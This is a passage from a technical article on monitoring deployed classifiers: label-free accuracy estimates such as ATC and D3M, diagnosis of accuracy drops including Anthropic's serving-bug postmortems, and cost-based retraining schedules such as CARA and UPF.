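Filling in the missing labels doesn't always help. In the simulation where positive cases took longer to confirm but every label eventually arrived, it raised the recall error from 0.3 points to 5.5. When the model's own decisions also prevented many labels from ever arriving, it cut the error from 44 points to 9.

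Drift can also undo the calibration. Solozobov warns that a version of average confidence in NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, typically overestimates the model's performance under concept drift. If new slang causes the moderation classifier to make more errors without lowering its confidence, average confidence stays at 94%.

### A confidence cut-off

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that doesn't need true probabilities. Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC, works in three steps:

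1. On labelled data from before release, measure the error rate. Suppose the model got 60 of 1,000 posts wrong.
2. Find the cut-off that puts the same share of posts below it. Here that is the confidence that only the 60 least certain decisions fall short of, say 0.71. They don't have to be the 60 that were wrong.
3. On current traffic, count the share of decisions below the cut-off. If it is 9.5%, estimated accuracy is 90.5%.

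ATC assumes that the share of decisions below the old cut-off still matches the error rate after the data change. Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text datasets, using real labels only to check the estimates. They also tried a version that replaces maximum confidence with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the answers. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy for some of their tests, in percentage points:

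| Test | Average confidence, uncorrected | After temperature scaling | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 16.8 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet objects in new image collections | 18.1 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Thirty kinds of object, subtypes absent from training | 44.0 | 26.3 | 10.6 |
| Non-living objects, subtypes absent from training | 41.7 | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in all five. But its error on online comments, the data closest to the moderation example, was 7.1 points, which is more than the team's tolerance of four points. Its largest errors came on subtypes the model had never seen, and the moderation classifier faces the same situation when a new community joins.

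### Disagreement among models

Models trained on the same data can agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Garg and colleagues also tested an older method that uses the disagreement rate between two separately trained copies of a model as an estimate of the model's error rate. The estimate was off by 16.7 points on the online comments.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to raise an alert without estimating accuracy. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

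1. **Train.** The network gets a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over its scores instead of one fixed set. The average prediction serves as the model's normal output, and random draws serve as alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** The method takes a random batch of m held-out inputs, draws K sets of alternative predictions, and records the largest share on which any set differs from the normal output. It repeats this for many batches to learn which levels of disagreement are usual.
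3. **Deploy.** It computes the same figure for m new inputs and raises an alert if the result is in the top 10% of the usual levels.

If the inputs haven't changed, the false-alarm rate is about 10% per batch. In tests with known falls in accuracy, D3M detected these shares of them:

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
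| Photographs from a newer collection | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

D3M's results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 inputs, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is noisy on small batches. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, had detection rates of 82%, 83% and 96% at 50 inputs, but it requires keeping the training data and fine-tuning a model during monitoring, neither of which D3M requires.

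They also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later half-years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients outside that range, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the change.

The proof behind D3M assumes that the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept drift. Even under that assumption, some harmful shifts don't make the alternative models disagree more on the new data than on the old. D3M then detects the shift at a rate of the same order as its false-alarm rate, however many inputs the team collects. Such shifts are less likely when the original model is more accurate. D3M also counts any rise in the error rate as harmful, so it can raise an alert while accuracy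 is still above the moderation team's 90% floor.

### Two worlds with identical inputs

No improvement to these methods can remove their dependence on assumptions. Suppose 6% of posts are borderline insults, which the classifier always leaves up.

- **World A:** The platform keeps its rule, under which these posts are acceptable. The classifier is 94% accurate.
- **World B:** At midnight the platform bans borderline insults. The classifier is now wrong about all of them, so it is 88% accurate.

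Users write the same posts in both worlds. Let U be everything that a method without new labels can use: the old labelled data, the model, the current posts, and any confidence score or disagreement computed from them. U has the same distribution in both worlds, because only the correct answers differ. Any accuracy estimate m(U) therefore has the same distribution too. Whatever value m takes,

|m − 94| + |m − 88| ≥ 6,

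so the average error is at least three points in one of the worlds. An alarm computed from U also goes off with the same probability q in both. In World A it is a false alarm, and in World B it is a detection. If the team keeps false alarms to 5%, it detects the fall only 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. More unlabelled posts don't help. Neither does an automatic judge that still applies the old rule.

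Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Without assumptions about the classifier, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine its accuracy on the new data only if they also determine the new relation between inputs and answers.

One such assumption is the type of drift, but the inputs may not reveal it. Suppose a simple classifier flags every post that contains a word from a list. Violations make up 10% of posts, and a listed word appears in 70% of violations and 3% of harmless posts, so accuracy is 94.3%. The share of posts with a listed word then rises from 9.7% to 25%. If such posts are as likely to be violations as before (covariate shift), accuracy is now 90.5%, which is above the floor. If violations have become more common but contain listed words as often as before (label shift), accuracy is 88.1%, which is below the floor.

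Solozobov's test on about 590,000 card transactions shows the same limit. He introduced artificial drift and simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. When the inputs changed, with or without other drift, a combination of signals that needed no labels detected the change in every monitoring window. It never detected a change in the relation between transactions and fraud when the inputs stayed the same. Fraudsters have a reason to create that kind of drift, because they try to make their payments look like everyone else's.

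### Using early signals to order labels

The most useful response to an early signal is to order labels sooner, as Ginart and colleagues' MLDemon does. Suppose average confidence drops on the day accuracy falls to 88%. The team draws 80 random posts from that day's traffic, using the labels it holds in reserve for unusual traffic, and asks reviewers to put them at the front of the queue. About half of such samples would contain ten or more errors at 88% accuracy, but only about 2% would at 94%. If the labels come back in two days, the team has a good chance of confirming the fall on day three instead of around day 18. Even if the labels take the normal seven days, the team avoids the wait for a weekly sample to be completed. Before a planned rule change, the team can have reviewers ready without waiting for a signal.

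A signal computed without labels shouldn't close an alert, justify retraining or replace the weekly sample. Accuracy can fall without triggering the signal, as in World B, and a harmless shift can trigger it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the false-alarm guarantees of monitors without any labels depend on calibration assumptions that are hard to check.

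## Finding the cause of a fall in accuracy

After an alert, the team knows that measured accuracy is low but not why. At one of the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, a participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

Suppose this week's sample has 352 right decisions out of 400, or 88%, down from 94%. There are five possible explanations, and most of them don't call for retraining:

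| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fresh random sample | Accuracy is back near 94% | Close the alert |
| Changed labelling | Blind relabelling of old posts | Old posts get different labels | Correct the guidelines or brief the reviewers |
| Pipeline or serving fault | Replay of a reference set, comparison of logged inputs | The same posts get different decisions, or inputs are missing or altered | Repair or roll back |
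| Changed mix of traffic | Decomposition by slice | Accuracy within each slice is steady | Improve the weak slice or send it to reviewers |
| Changed relation between input and answer | Comparison of similar old and new cases | Similar cases now have different correct answers | Retrain on fresh labels |

The order of the tests matters because the later ones rely on the earlier ones. Accuracy by slice means little if the labels are wrong, and a broken pipeline can look like a change in the traffic. But the team should start the replay immediately because it takes minutes and needs no labels, while a fresh sample can take a week. There may be several causes, so the team should estimate how much of the six-point fall each one caused before it stops looking.

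Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a similar order for tracing a shift: first find the responsible subsystem, then the faulty component, and only then look for an explanation in the outside world. Experience at Google is another reason to check the surrounding software systems early. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined almost 15 years of outages in one large machine-learning pipeline and found that most had little to do with machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, attributes 30% of outages to problems inherent to machine learning and 40% to problems inherent to distributed systems. These figures are only a rough guide to the causes of a gradual loss of accuracy, which is harder to notice than an outage.

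### Chance and labelling

The team needs only about 200 fresh labels to confirm a fall from 94% to 88%. A sample of that size will contain 18 or more errors about 6% of the time if accuracy is still 94%, and about 93% of the time if it is 88%.

The team also has to decide which traffic to sample. A second sample from the week of the alert tests whether the first one was misleading. A sample from today's traffic tests whether the problem persists. If a bad setting went live on Tuesday and someone reversed it on Friday, the first test would confirm the fall, and the second would show that accuracy had recovered. With 400 labels, the team can run both. Neither test can detect a labelling problem, because the same reviewers would repeat their mistakes.

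To check whether labelling has changed, the team relabels old posts, as it would to check new guidelines. It takes 200 posts from a month when accuracy was 94%, hides the old labels and the classifier's decisions, and mixes the posts into the reviewers' normal queue. If the number of correct decisions drops from 188 to about 176 under the new labels, the change in labelling explains the whole six-point fall. Reviewers are never perfectly consistent. If they change 5% of the labels at random, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 percentage points, so the test can detect a six-point effect but not a one-point effect.

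Old posts can also get new labels because the language has changed. If a harmless phrase becomes a slur in May, reviewers in June may mark a post from March as a violation. The team should read the posts whose labels changed before it blames the reviewers.

### Replaying a reference set

For a replay, the team stores a fixed set of raw posts with the scores that the classifier gave them at release. It later sends these posts through the live system by the same route as a user's post and compares the new scores with the stored ones. The network has not changed, so each post should get the same score, apart from small rounding differences. A larger difference means that something in the system has changed.

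To find the fault, the team runs the same posts through the current system and a saved copy of the system as it was at release. They compare the two systems' outputs after each step, such as cleaning the text, splitting it into tokens and computing the scores. The fault is probably in the first step where the outputs differ.

Some faults affect only part of the traffic. If a fault affects a share s of requests, the chance that n independent replays all miss it is

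(1 − s)^n.

The team needs 18 replays for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects 16% of requests, and 373 for a fault that affects 0.8%.

A language model rented from a provider as an automatic judge may give different results for identical requests, in which case exact comparison can't show whether the model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compared average log probabilities instead in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services and recorded the log probabilities of the first output token. They flagged 37 suspected changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year. But the method can't distinguish a new model from a change in hardware or software, and none of the providers they contacted confirmed a change.

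### Comparing logged inputs

A replay misses faults in the steps before the point where stored posts enter the system. If the app stops sending image captions, the stored posts still have theirs, so the classifier still makes the right decisions in the replay. The team therefore also compares the inputs that the classifier received this week with those in its training data. Useful measures include the share of empty fields, the length of posts and the share of posts with emoji. With 700,000 posts a week, almost any difference is statistically significant, so its size and timing are more informative than its significance. If 15% of training posts contain emoji but no post has contained any since Tuesday's software update, the update probably caused the change.

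The cause is often unclear. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening drops, customers may be listening less, or the system may have failed to match some customers to their listening records and filled in zeros. A real drop in listening may call for retraining the model, and a matching failure may call for repairing the system.

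Researchers simulated a change in the customers and a matching failure, and tried to estimate the model's F1 score in each case. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are right. A standard method that assumes the customers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had. After the matching failure, it was off by 0.16, while assuming that the score had not changed gave an error of 0.09.

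Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the suspected fault on labelled data and compute

repair gain = accuracy on current traffic without the fault − accuracy on current traffic with it.

The moderation team could take 1,000 labelled posts, weight them to match current traffic, and measure the model's accuracy on them with and without emoji. If removing the emoji lowers accuracy from 94% to 89%, the faulty update that strips emoji explains about five points of the six-point fall. Retraining on posts without emoji might recover some of that accuracy, but the new model's inputs would shift again once someone fixed the update.

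Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, found a data fault in a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from one hospital to another. Their tests singled out one input, the number of emergency visits, because both its distribution and its relation to the outcome seemed to have changed. Changes in both can mean that an input is defined differently, and the two hospitals did extract this number differently. After a correction, shifts in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup the test could find.

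### Serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models complained that answers had become worse. Anthropic's McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traces the problem to three overlapping bugs:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A change in load balancing on 29 August raised the share to 16% at its peak two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected repeatedly.
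- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code.
- **A compiler bug.** A code change released the same day exposed an old fault that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and the company had no clear way to link complaints to recent infrastructure changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for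 detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Engineers corrected the routing, reversed the faulty setting and code change, and replaced an approximate calculation with an exact one. Retraining would not have helped, because a new model on the same servers would have been affected by the same faults. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which is similar to replaying a reference set. Replays would have needed many separate sessions to catch the routing error, because repeated messages in one session usually reached the same server. Even 373 sessions might not have been enough in the early weeks, because a misrouted request can still get a normal-looking answer.

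A second case, from spring 2026, gives a reason to run the replay through the same product that users use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. None affected the API that developers use to call the model directly, so a replay through the API would have missed them. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. A broader set of tests later linked the instruction to a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

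Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents at Microsoft, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. Of the serious incidents they analysed, code bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. Engineers resolved 15.2% by rolling back, which can restore service before anyone has found the exact fault.

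### Decomposing a fall by slice

If the labels and the system are sound, the next suspect is the mix of traffic. Suppose the classifier is right on 96% of English posts and 86% of others. When 80% of posts are in English, overall accuracy is

0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 86% = 94%.

If the English share falls to 40%, it is

0.4 × 96% + 0.6 × 86% = 90%.

Overall accuracy has fallen by four points, although the classifier is as good as before on both slices.

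In general, let w_s be slice s's share of traffic and a_s its accuracy, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the current one. Then

A₁ − A₀ = Σ (w_s1 − w_s0) a_s0 + Σ w_s1 (a_s1 − a_s0).

The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of changes in accuracy within slices. In the example, the first is −4 points and the second is zero. Singh and colleagues use the same formula with individual inputs in place of slices.

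When both the mix of posts and the accuracy within a slice change, the number of lost points attributed to each depends on the order of calculation. Suppose accuracy on non-English posts also falls, from 86% to 82%, so that overall accuracy is 87.6%. The formula changes the mix first, which attributes 4 of the 6.4 lost points to the mix and 2.4 to the fall within the slice. Changing the accuracy first attributes 5.6 to the mix and 0.8 to the fall within the slice. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over all possible orders. Here, that attributes 4.8 points to the mix and 1.6 to the fall within the slice.

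The team can count each slice's share of traffic exactly if it can identify the language of every post, but it has to estimate accuracy from labels. With 1,600 labels from the earlier period and 400 from this week, the estimate of the within-slice effect has a margin of error of about ±3.7 points, so an estimate of zero doesn't rule out a real decline of two or three points. Broad slices can also hide a change in mix. If non-English traffic shifts from Spanish to Polish and the classifier is worse at Polish, its accuracy on "other languages" falls even though its accuracy on each language is unchanged.

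When only the mix has changed, retraining on the old data would not help, but retraining with more examples of the weak slice can help if it had too few. Raising accuracy on non-English posts from 86% to 90% would bring the overall figure to 92.4%, and returning it to 94% would require 92.7% on those posts. To see whether more examples would help, the team can train one copy of the model on half of its non-English examples and another on all of them. If the second copy is clearly better on non-English posts, more examples will probably improve it further. If the two are equally good, those posts may be harder to judge, and sending the doubtful ones to human reviewers is a better use of money.

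*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) similarly divides a drop in performance into three parts, which are due to an increase in hard but familiar examples, examples that were rare or absent in training, and a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. New training examples are most likely to help with the last two.

### A changed relation between input and answer

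On the moderation platform, blind relabelling already detects many changes of this kind, such as a rewritten rule or a word with a new meaning. If a rule change is deliberate, the classifier needs retraining.

When labels record later outcomes, such as fraud, nobody can relabel old cases. A payment company can instead check whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed by comparing similar cases from before and after the fall. If 1% of small foreign payments from new accounts used to be fraudulent and 4% are now, the relation has probably changed. For a broader comparison, the company can weight the old labelled cases so that their mix of inputs matches the current one. If the model's accuracy is 93% on the weighted old cases but 88% on current ones, the change in inputs accounts for one point of the fall from 94%, and the other five points remain unexplained. Both comparisons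 cover only recorded inputs, so a change in something the company doesn't record will also look like a changed relation.

The fitting response is to retrain on labels from after the change, and to relabel or drop old examples whose labels are now wrong. The update need not cover all traffic. Singh and colleagues took a neural network trained to predict public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where its AUC was 69.2%. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 73.0%. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic inputs their tests had flagged, raised the AUC to 74.8%, though the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. General retraining had made the model worse for one subgroup, where the AUC was 41.8% after that retraining and 66.4% after the targeted update, but both figures are very imprecise.

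## Deciding whether retraining is worth its cost

Even when fresh training data would fix a fall in accuracy, the team has to decide whether to pay for a new model. Suppose accuracy has dropped from 94% to 90% and retraining would restore the four points. On 100,000 decisions a day, that means 4,000 fewer errors. If an error costs $0.50 on average, the new model saves $2,000 a day, and a retraining that costs $60,000 pays for itself in 30 days. In general, the break-even time in days is

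c / (e × N × g),

where c is the cost of retraining, e the cost of an error, N the number of decisions a day and g the gain in accuracy. The count starts when the new model goes live, which may be weeks after the decision.

The $60,000 should cover everything the team would spend only because it retrains. *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation* (Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl, 2015) counts computation, delayed predictions, labelling and data transfer. *AMUSE* (Chislett, Vallejos and colleagues, 2024) adds analysts' time and, for medical models, the evaluation needed to show that a new version is safe.

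The $0.50 cost per error is an average that depends on the mix of errors. If a missed violation costs five times as much as a wrong flag, the mix at release implies $1.25 per missed violation and $0.25 per wrong flag. In the earlier example, where missed violations more than doubled while accuracy stayed at 94%, errors would then cost $1,800 a day more. A retraining that restored the old mix would pay for itself in 33 days.

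The choice of performance measure can greatly change how often a model is retrained. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a program to decide when to update a flight-delay classifier. The program made about 169 updates when rewarded for accuracy and about eight when rewarded for F1. The classifier was barely better than guessing, so this is weak evidence about which schedule is better.

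### When the gain is uncertain

The four-point gain is a forecast. Retraining would take 17 days to cover its cost if the true gain is seven points, and 120 days if it is one point. There may also be a one-in-four chance that the new model is no better and the team doesn't release it. That lowers the expected gain to three points, and the expected saving then takes 40 days to cover the cost.

Future drift matters because it can change the accuracy gap between the two models. If both lose accuracy at the same rate, the gap stays at four points and the break-even time doesn't change. If only the old model keeps declining, by 0.2 points a week, retraining pays for itself in 27 days. If an election caused the drop in accuracy and the old model recovers steadily over eight weeks, retraining saves $56,000 in total, which is less than it costs.

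A later change can also end the gain abruptly, for example when a new rule makes both models obsolete. If the team knows the change will come in 20 days, retraining now loses $20,000. If the change is equally likely on any day and comes after 60 days on average, the expected saving is $120,000, twice the cost of retraining. But there is a 39% chance that the change comes within 30 days, in which case the team loses money.

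### The gap to the replacement

None of these sums contains the alert threshold. The saving depends on how much better the replacement would be than the current model:

| Current accuracy | Expected accuracy after retraining | Saving per day | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 96% | $2,000 | 30 days |
| 90% | 94% | $2,000 | 30 days |
| 89% | 90% | $500 | 120 days |
| 89% | 89% | $0 | never |

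A rule that retrains below 90% would act in the last two cases and ignore the first.

Accuracy can easily fall below a required level for reasons that retraining won't fix. Suppose 5% of the posts a classifier labels are short replies whose meaning depends on the conversation, which the classifier doesn't receive. It is right on 75% of these and on 95% of other posts, or 94% overall. During a heated public debate, the share of such replies rises to 30% and accuracy falls to 89%. If 75% is the best that any model can do without seeing the conversation, a retrained classifier will also be 89% accurate. A team that has promised users 90% accuracy should instead send doubtful replies to reviewers or add the conversation to the classifier's inputs.

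Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) construct a similar case in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. Live inputs move towards the boundary between two classes, where the model makes most of its mistakes, while the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Errors increase, but training on the new data would produce the same model again.

The team can often find out whether retraining will help before paying the full cost. Suppose retraining costs $60,000, of which $10,000 pays for training and the rest for validation and release. The team thinks retraining is equally likely to gain four points of accuracy or nothing, and that a four-point gain would last 90 days and be worth $180,000. If it commits to the full cost at the start, its expected profit is $30,000. If it first trains a trial model, and stops if that model is no better than the deployed one on labelled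 posts, its expected profit is $55,000.

Žliobaitė and colleagues treat each update as an investment and measure its return afterwards. They keep the old model running beside the new one until the next update, add up the difference in their errors, and divide by the cost of the update. On eight months of data from a chemical reactor, the model was most accurate when they updated it after every observation, but the return, counting only the cost of computation, was highest with an update every 54 observations.

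Return on investment shows whether past updates were worthwhile, but a team shouldn't choose between options on that ratio alone. A $10,000 update that raises accuracy by one point for 90 days saves $45,000, or 4.5 times its cost. The $60,000 retraining saves $180,000, or three times its cost, but its profit is $120,000, compared with $35,000 for the smaller update.

Chislett and colleagues use the same gap to train an automatic retraining policy. The policy's reward for an update is the new model's accuracy minus the old model's on the same data, minus a penalty. Because a real system offers few chances to learn, the policy is first trained on simulated drift. It uses the model's recent accuracy, its accuracy at the last update and the time since then. The simulated drift has to resemble the drift that later occurs, and the published tests also used simulated data.

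### Total cost over a period

A single break-even sum compares retraining now with never retraining. The team could also retrain next month, or several times. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore look for the schedule with the lowest total cost over T periods:

C = cR + eN(p₁ + … + p_T).

Here R is the number of retrainings, N is now the number of decisions per period, and p_t is the error rate in period t of whichever model is then in use. Dividing by eN gives

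C / eN = αR + p₁ + … + p_T, with α = c / eN.

The cost ratio α is the cost of one retraining expressed as an error rate. For the moderation team, with weekly periods, α is 60,000 / (0.50 × 700,000) = 0.171. One retraining therefore costs as much as an error rate 17.1 percentage points higher for one week, or four points higher for 30 days.

Suppose the current model would have a 10% error rate over the next 12 weeks and a retrained one would have a 6% error rate. Keeping the current model would cost $420,000 in errors. Retraining immediately would bring the total cost to $312,000, and retraining after six weeks would bring it to $396,000.

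Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between two models trained one period apart. After r retrainings, one more can make the training data at most T − r periods fresher, and the benefit can last at most T − r periods. It therefore saves at most L(T − r)². If

L(T − r)² < α,

more than r retrainings can't pay. Suppose the team has just trained its classifier, will use it for five weeks, and L is 0.5 points. Then 0.005 × 25 = 0.125, which is less than 0.171, so the team should not retrain at all in that time.

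The published formula, R ≤ T − √(α/L), can set the limit on retrainings one too low. With one period left and α smaller than L, it rules out a retraining that might be worthwhile, while the condition above does not. Both are loose and can allow retraining that isn't worthwhile. On one synthetic dataset, the limit ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, but the best schedule included no retraining from about 0.5. In that test, L was the largest difference in the data, which a team can't know in advance. If data accumulate without drift, the team could estimate L from published scaling laws. According to one that Regol and colleagues cite for language models, doubling the training data lowers the loss by only about 6%.

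### CARA

To choose a schedule, the team needs error rates that it can't yet observe. CARA, the cost-aware retraining algorithm of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, estimates the cost of keeping an old model from labelled data and current inputs:

1. For each live input, average the old model's errors on recent labelled cases, giving more weight to cases that resemble the input.
2. Do the same with the labelled cases on which the model was trained.
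3. Subtract the second figure from the first and add up the differences over all live inputs. The result is the staleness cost, an estimate of the errors that a fresh model would avoid.

The weights matter because a model may have become worse only on inputs that nobody sends. The subtraction accounts for inputs that have become harder but on which a new model would do no better. CARA also expresses the cost of retraining in errors. For the moderation team, this is $60,000 / $0.50 per error = 120,000 errors.

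CARA has three variants:

- The threshold variant retrains when the current staleness cost reaches a limit.
- The cumulative variant retrains when the staleness cost added up since the last training reaches a limit.
- The periodic variant retrains at a fixed interval.

Each variant sets its limit or interval by replaying earlier data and choosing the value with the lowest total cost. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis used 25 earlier batches for this and then compared the results with the best schedule in hindsight. The table gives the average extra cost on three real datasets, using random forests as the models:

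| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, cumulative | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, periodic | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| DDM | 157% | 100% | 57% |

On the electricity price data, never retraining had a lower cost than two of the three CARA variants. ADWIN and DDM had the highest costs because they retrain whenever they detect a change, regardless of the cost of retraining.

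These costs use CARA's own estimate of staleness instead of actual errors, which favours CARA. ADWIN was more accurate than the threshold variant on all three datasets. On forest types, ADWIN's accuracy was 80% and the threshold variant's was 66%, but ADWIN retrained 43 times instead of 17. If errors are expensive, the extra retraining could be worthwhile.

Regol and colleagues dispute two of CARA's assumptions. CARA compares the old model with its own earlier record, which assumes that the task stays equally difficult. Suppose accuracy falls from 94% to 90% because posts of every kind have become harder to judge, and a new model would reach only 91%. CARA would count all four points as staleness, although retraining would recover only one. CARA also applies error rates from labelled cases to similar live inputs, which assumes that the data hardly change. Regol and colleagues further object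 that CARA sets its limits once, from old data, and doesn't revise them as results come in.

### Forecasting present and future models

Regol and colleagues' own method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster or UPF, predicts the error rates of both the current model and models that don't exist yet. It works as follows:

1. Collect the error rates of past models on later data. Seven earlier periods give 21 such results.
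2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the time between them, and the latest change in the average inputs.
3. Turn each prediction into a probability distribution, using the Beta distribution because error rates lie between 0 and 1.
4. Simulate the total cost over the remaining periods, once for retraining now and once for keeping the current model. Later decisions in the simulation follow the same rule.
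5. Take the 95% quantile of each cost, the level that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Retrain if that level is lower with retraining.
6. Repeat when the next period's results arrive.

Using a high quantile of the forecast cost counts against options whose cost is uncertain. Suppose retraining has a median cost of $410,000 and a 95% quantile of $460,000, while keeping the model has a median of $420,000 and a 95% quantile of $450,000. Retraining has the lower median, but UPF keeps the model because that option has the lower 95% quantile. In tests on six datasets, using the 95% quantile instead of the median lowered costs by 0.3% to 4% on five and raised them slightly on the electricity price dataset.

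The method treats the forecast errors of different periods as independent, so it can underestimate the total error. If each weekly forecast is typically off by one point, independent errors add up to about 3.5 points over 12 weeks. But if the new model is one point worse than expected every week, the errors add up to 12 points.

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on seven datasets: electricity prices, flight delays, fake restaurant and hotel reviews, game reviews, wildlife photographs and two synthetic sets. Each test had eight periods in which the model could be retrained. The wildlife test used neural networks, and the other six used XGBoost, which combines decision trees. The baselines were the three CARA variants and three drift detectors (ADWIN, FHDDM and KSWIN), with each detector run at two sensitivities.

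UPF had the lowest average cost over a range of cost ratios on six datasets, and CARA's threshold variant had the lowest on flight delays. Compared with the best baseline, UPF's cost was 18% lower on wildlife photographs, 8% lower on one synthetic dataset and 5% lower on electricity prices. On the other three of those six datasets, the difference was less than 0.5%. The wildlife result comes from only three trials, and UPF's cost there was still 22% higher than that of the best schedule chosen in hindsight.

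These are the results on electricity prices for a cheap and an expensive retraining:

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |

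UPF adjusted how often it retrained to the cost of retraining, while ADWIN retrained equally often in both cases. But at α = 0.9, neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrained, and their costs still differ by 0.10. On the same data their costs would have been equal, so the trials probably covered different stretches of data, and differences of that size mean little. Regol and colleagues also left out the subtraction in CARA's third step, so the version they tested differs slightly from the published one.

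On game reviews, when the retraining cost was low, UPF retrained about as often as it should have but at the wrong times, and did worse than methods that retrained more often. In a preliminary test on yearbook portraits similar to those Holzinger and Colletti used, UPF's cost was 0.0120, compared with 0.0195 for the best CARA variant and 0.0105 for the best schedule.

UPF requires a rough value of α and some records of past performance, according to *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, an account of the method from Cash App, the payment company where some of UPF's developers work. A team with only one model can create such records by training models on data up to earlier dates and testing them on later labels. This takes computation, but the team doesn't have to release any of those models. With 400 labels a week, though, each weekly error rate has a standard error of more than one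 percentage point, so four-week periods would be a better basis for the forecast.

### When an accuracy threshold is good enough

A fixed threshold avoids all this forecasting, and under some conditions it costs little more. Suppose a fresh model always starts at 94%, and its accuracy then falls by d a week. If the team retrains every τ weeks, the average cost per week, divided by eN, is

α/τ + dτ/2.

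The first term is the cost of retraining and the second is the average loss of accuracy. The sum is smallest when

τ = √(2α/d),

and by then accuracy has fallen by √(2αd). With the moderation team's α of 0.171, this gives:

| Decline per week | Best interval | Accuracy at which to retrain | Extra cost of always waiting for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 13.1 weeks | 91.4% | 9% |
| 0.47 points | 8.6 weeks | 90.0% | 0% |
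| 1 point | 5.9 weeks | 88.1% | 7% |

The 90% threshold is optimal for only one speed of drift, but it is nearly optimal for the others. Moderate errors in estimating costs also do little harm. Overestimating or underestimating α by a factor of two raises these costs by only about 6%. Regol and colleagues found similar tolerance on game reviews, where α had to be far off before UPF's total cost rose by more than 1%. But larger errors matter. If retraining costs $6,000 instead of $60,000 and accuracy falls by 0.47 points a week, the best threshold is 92.7%, and waiting for 90% costs 74% more.

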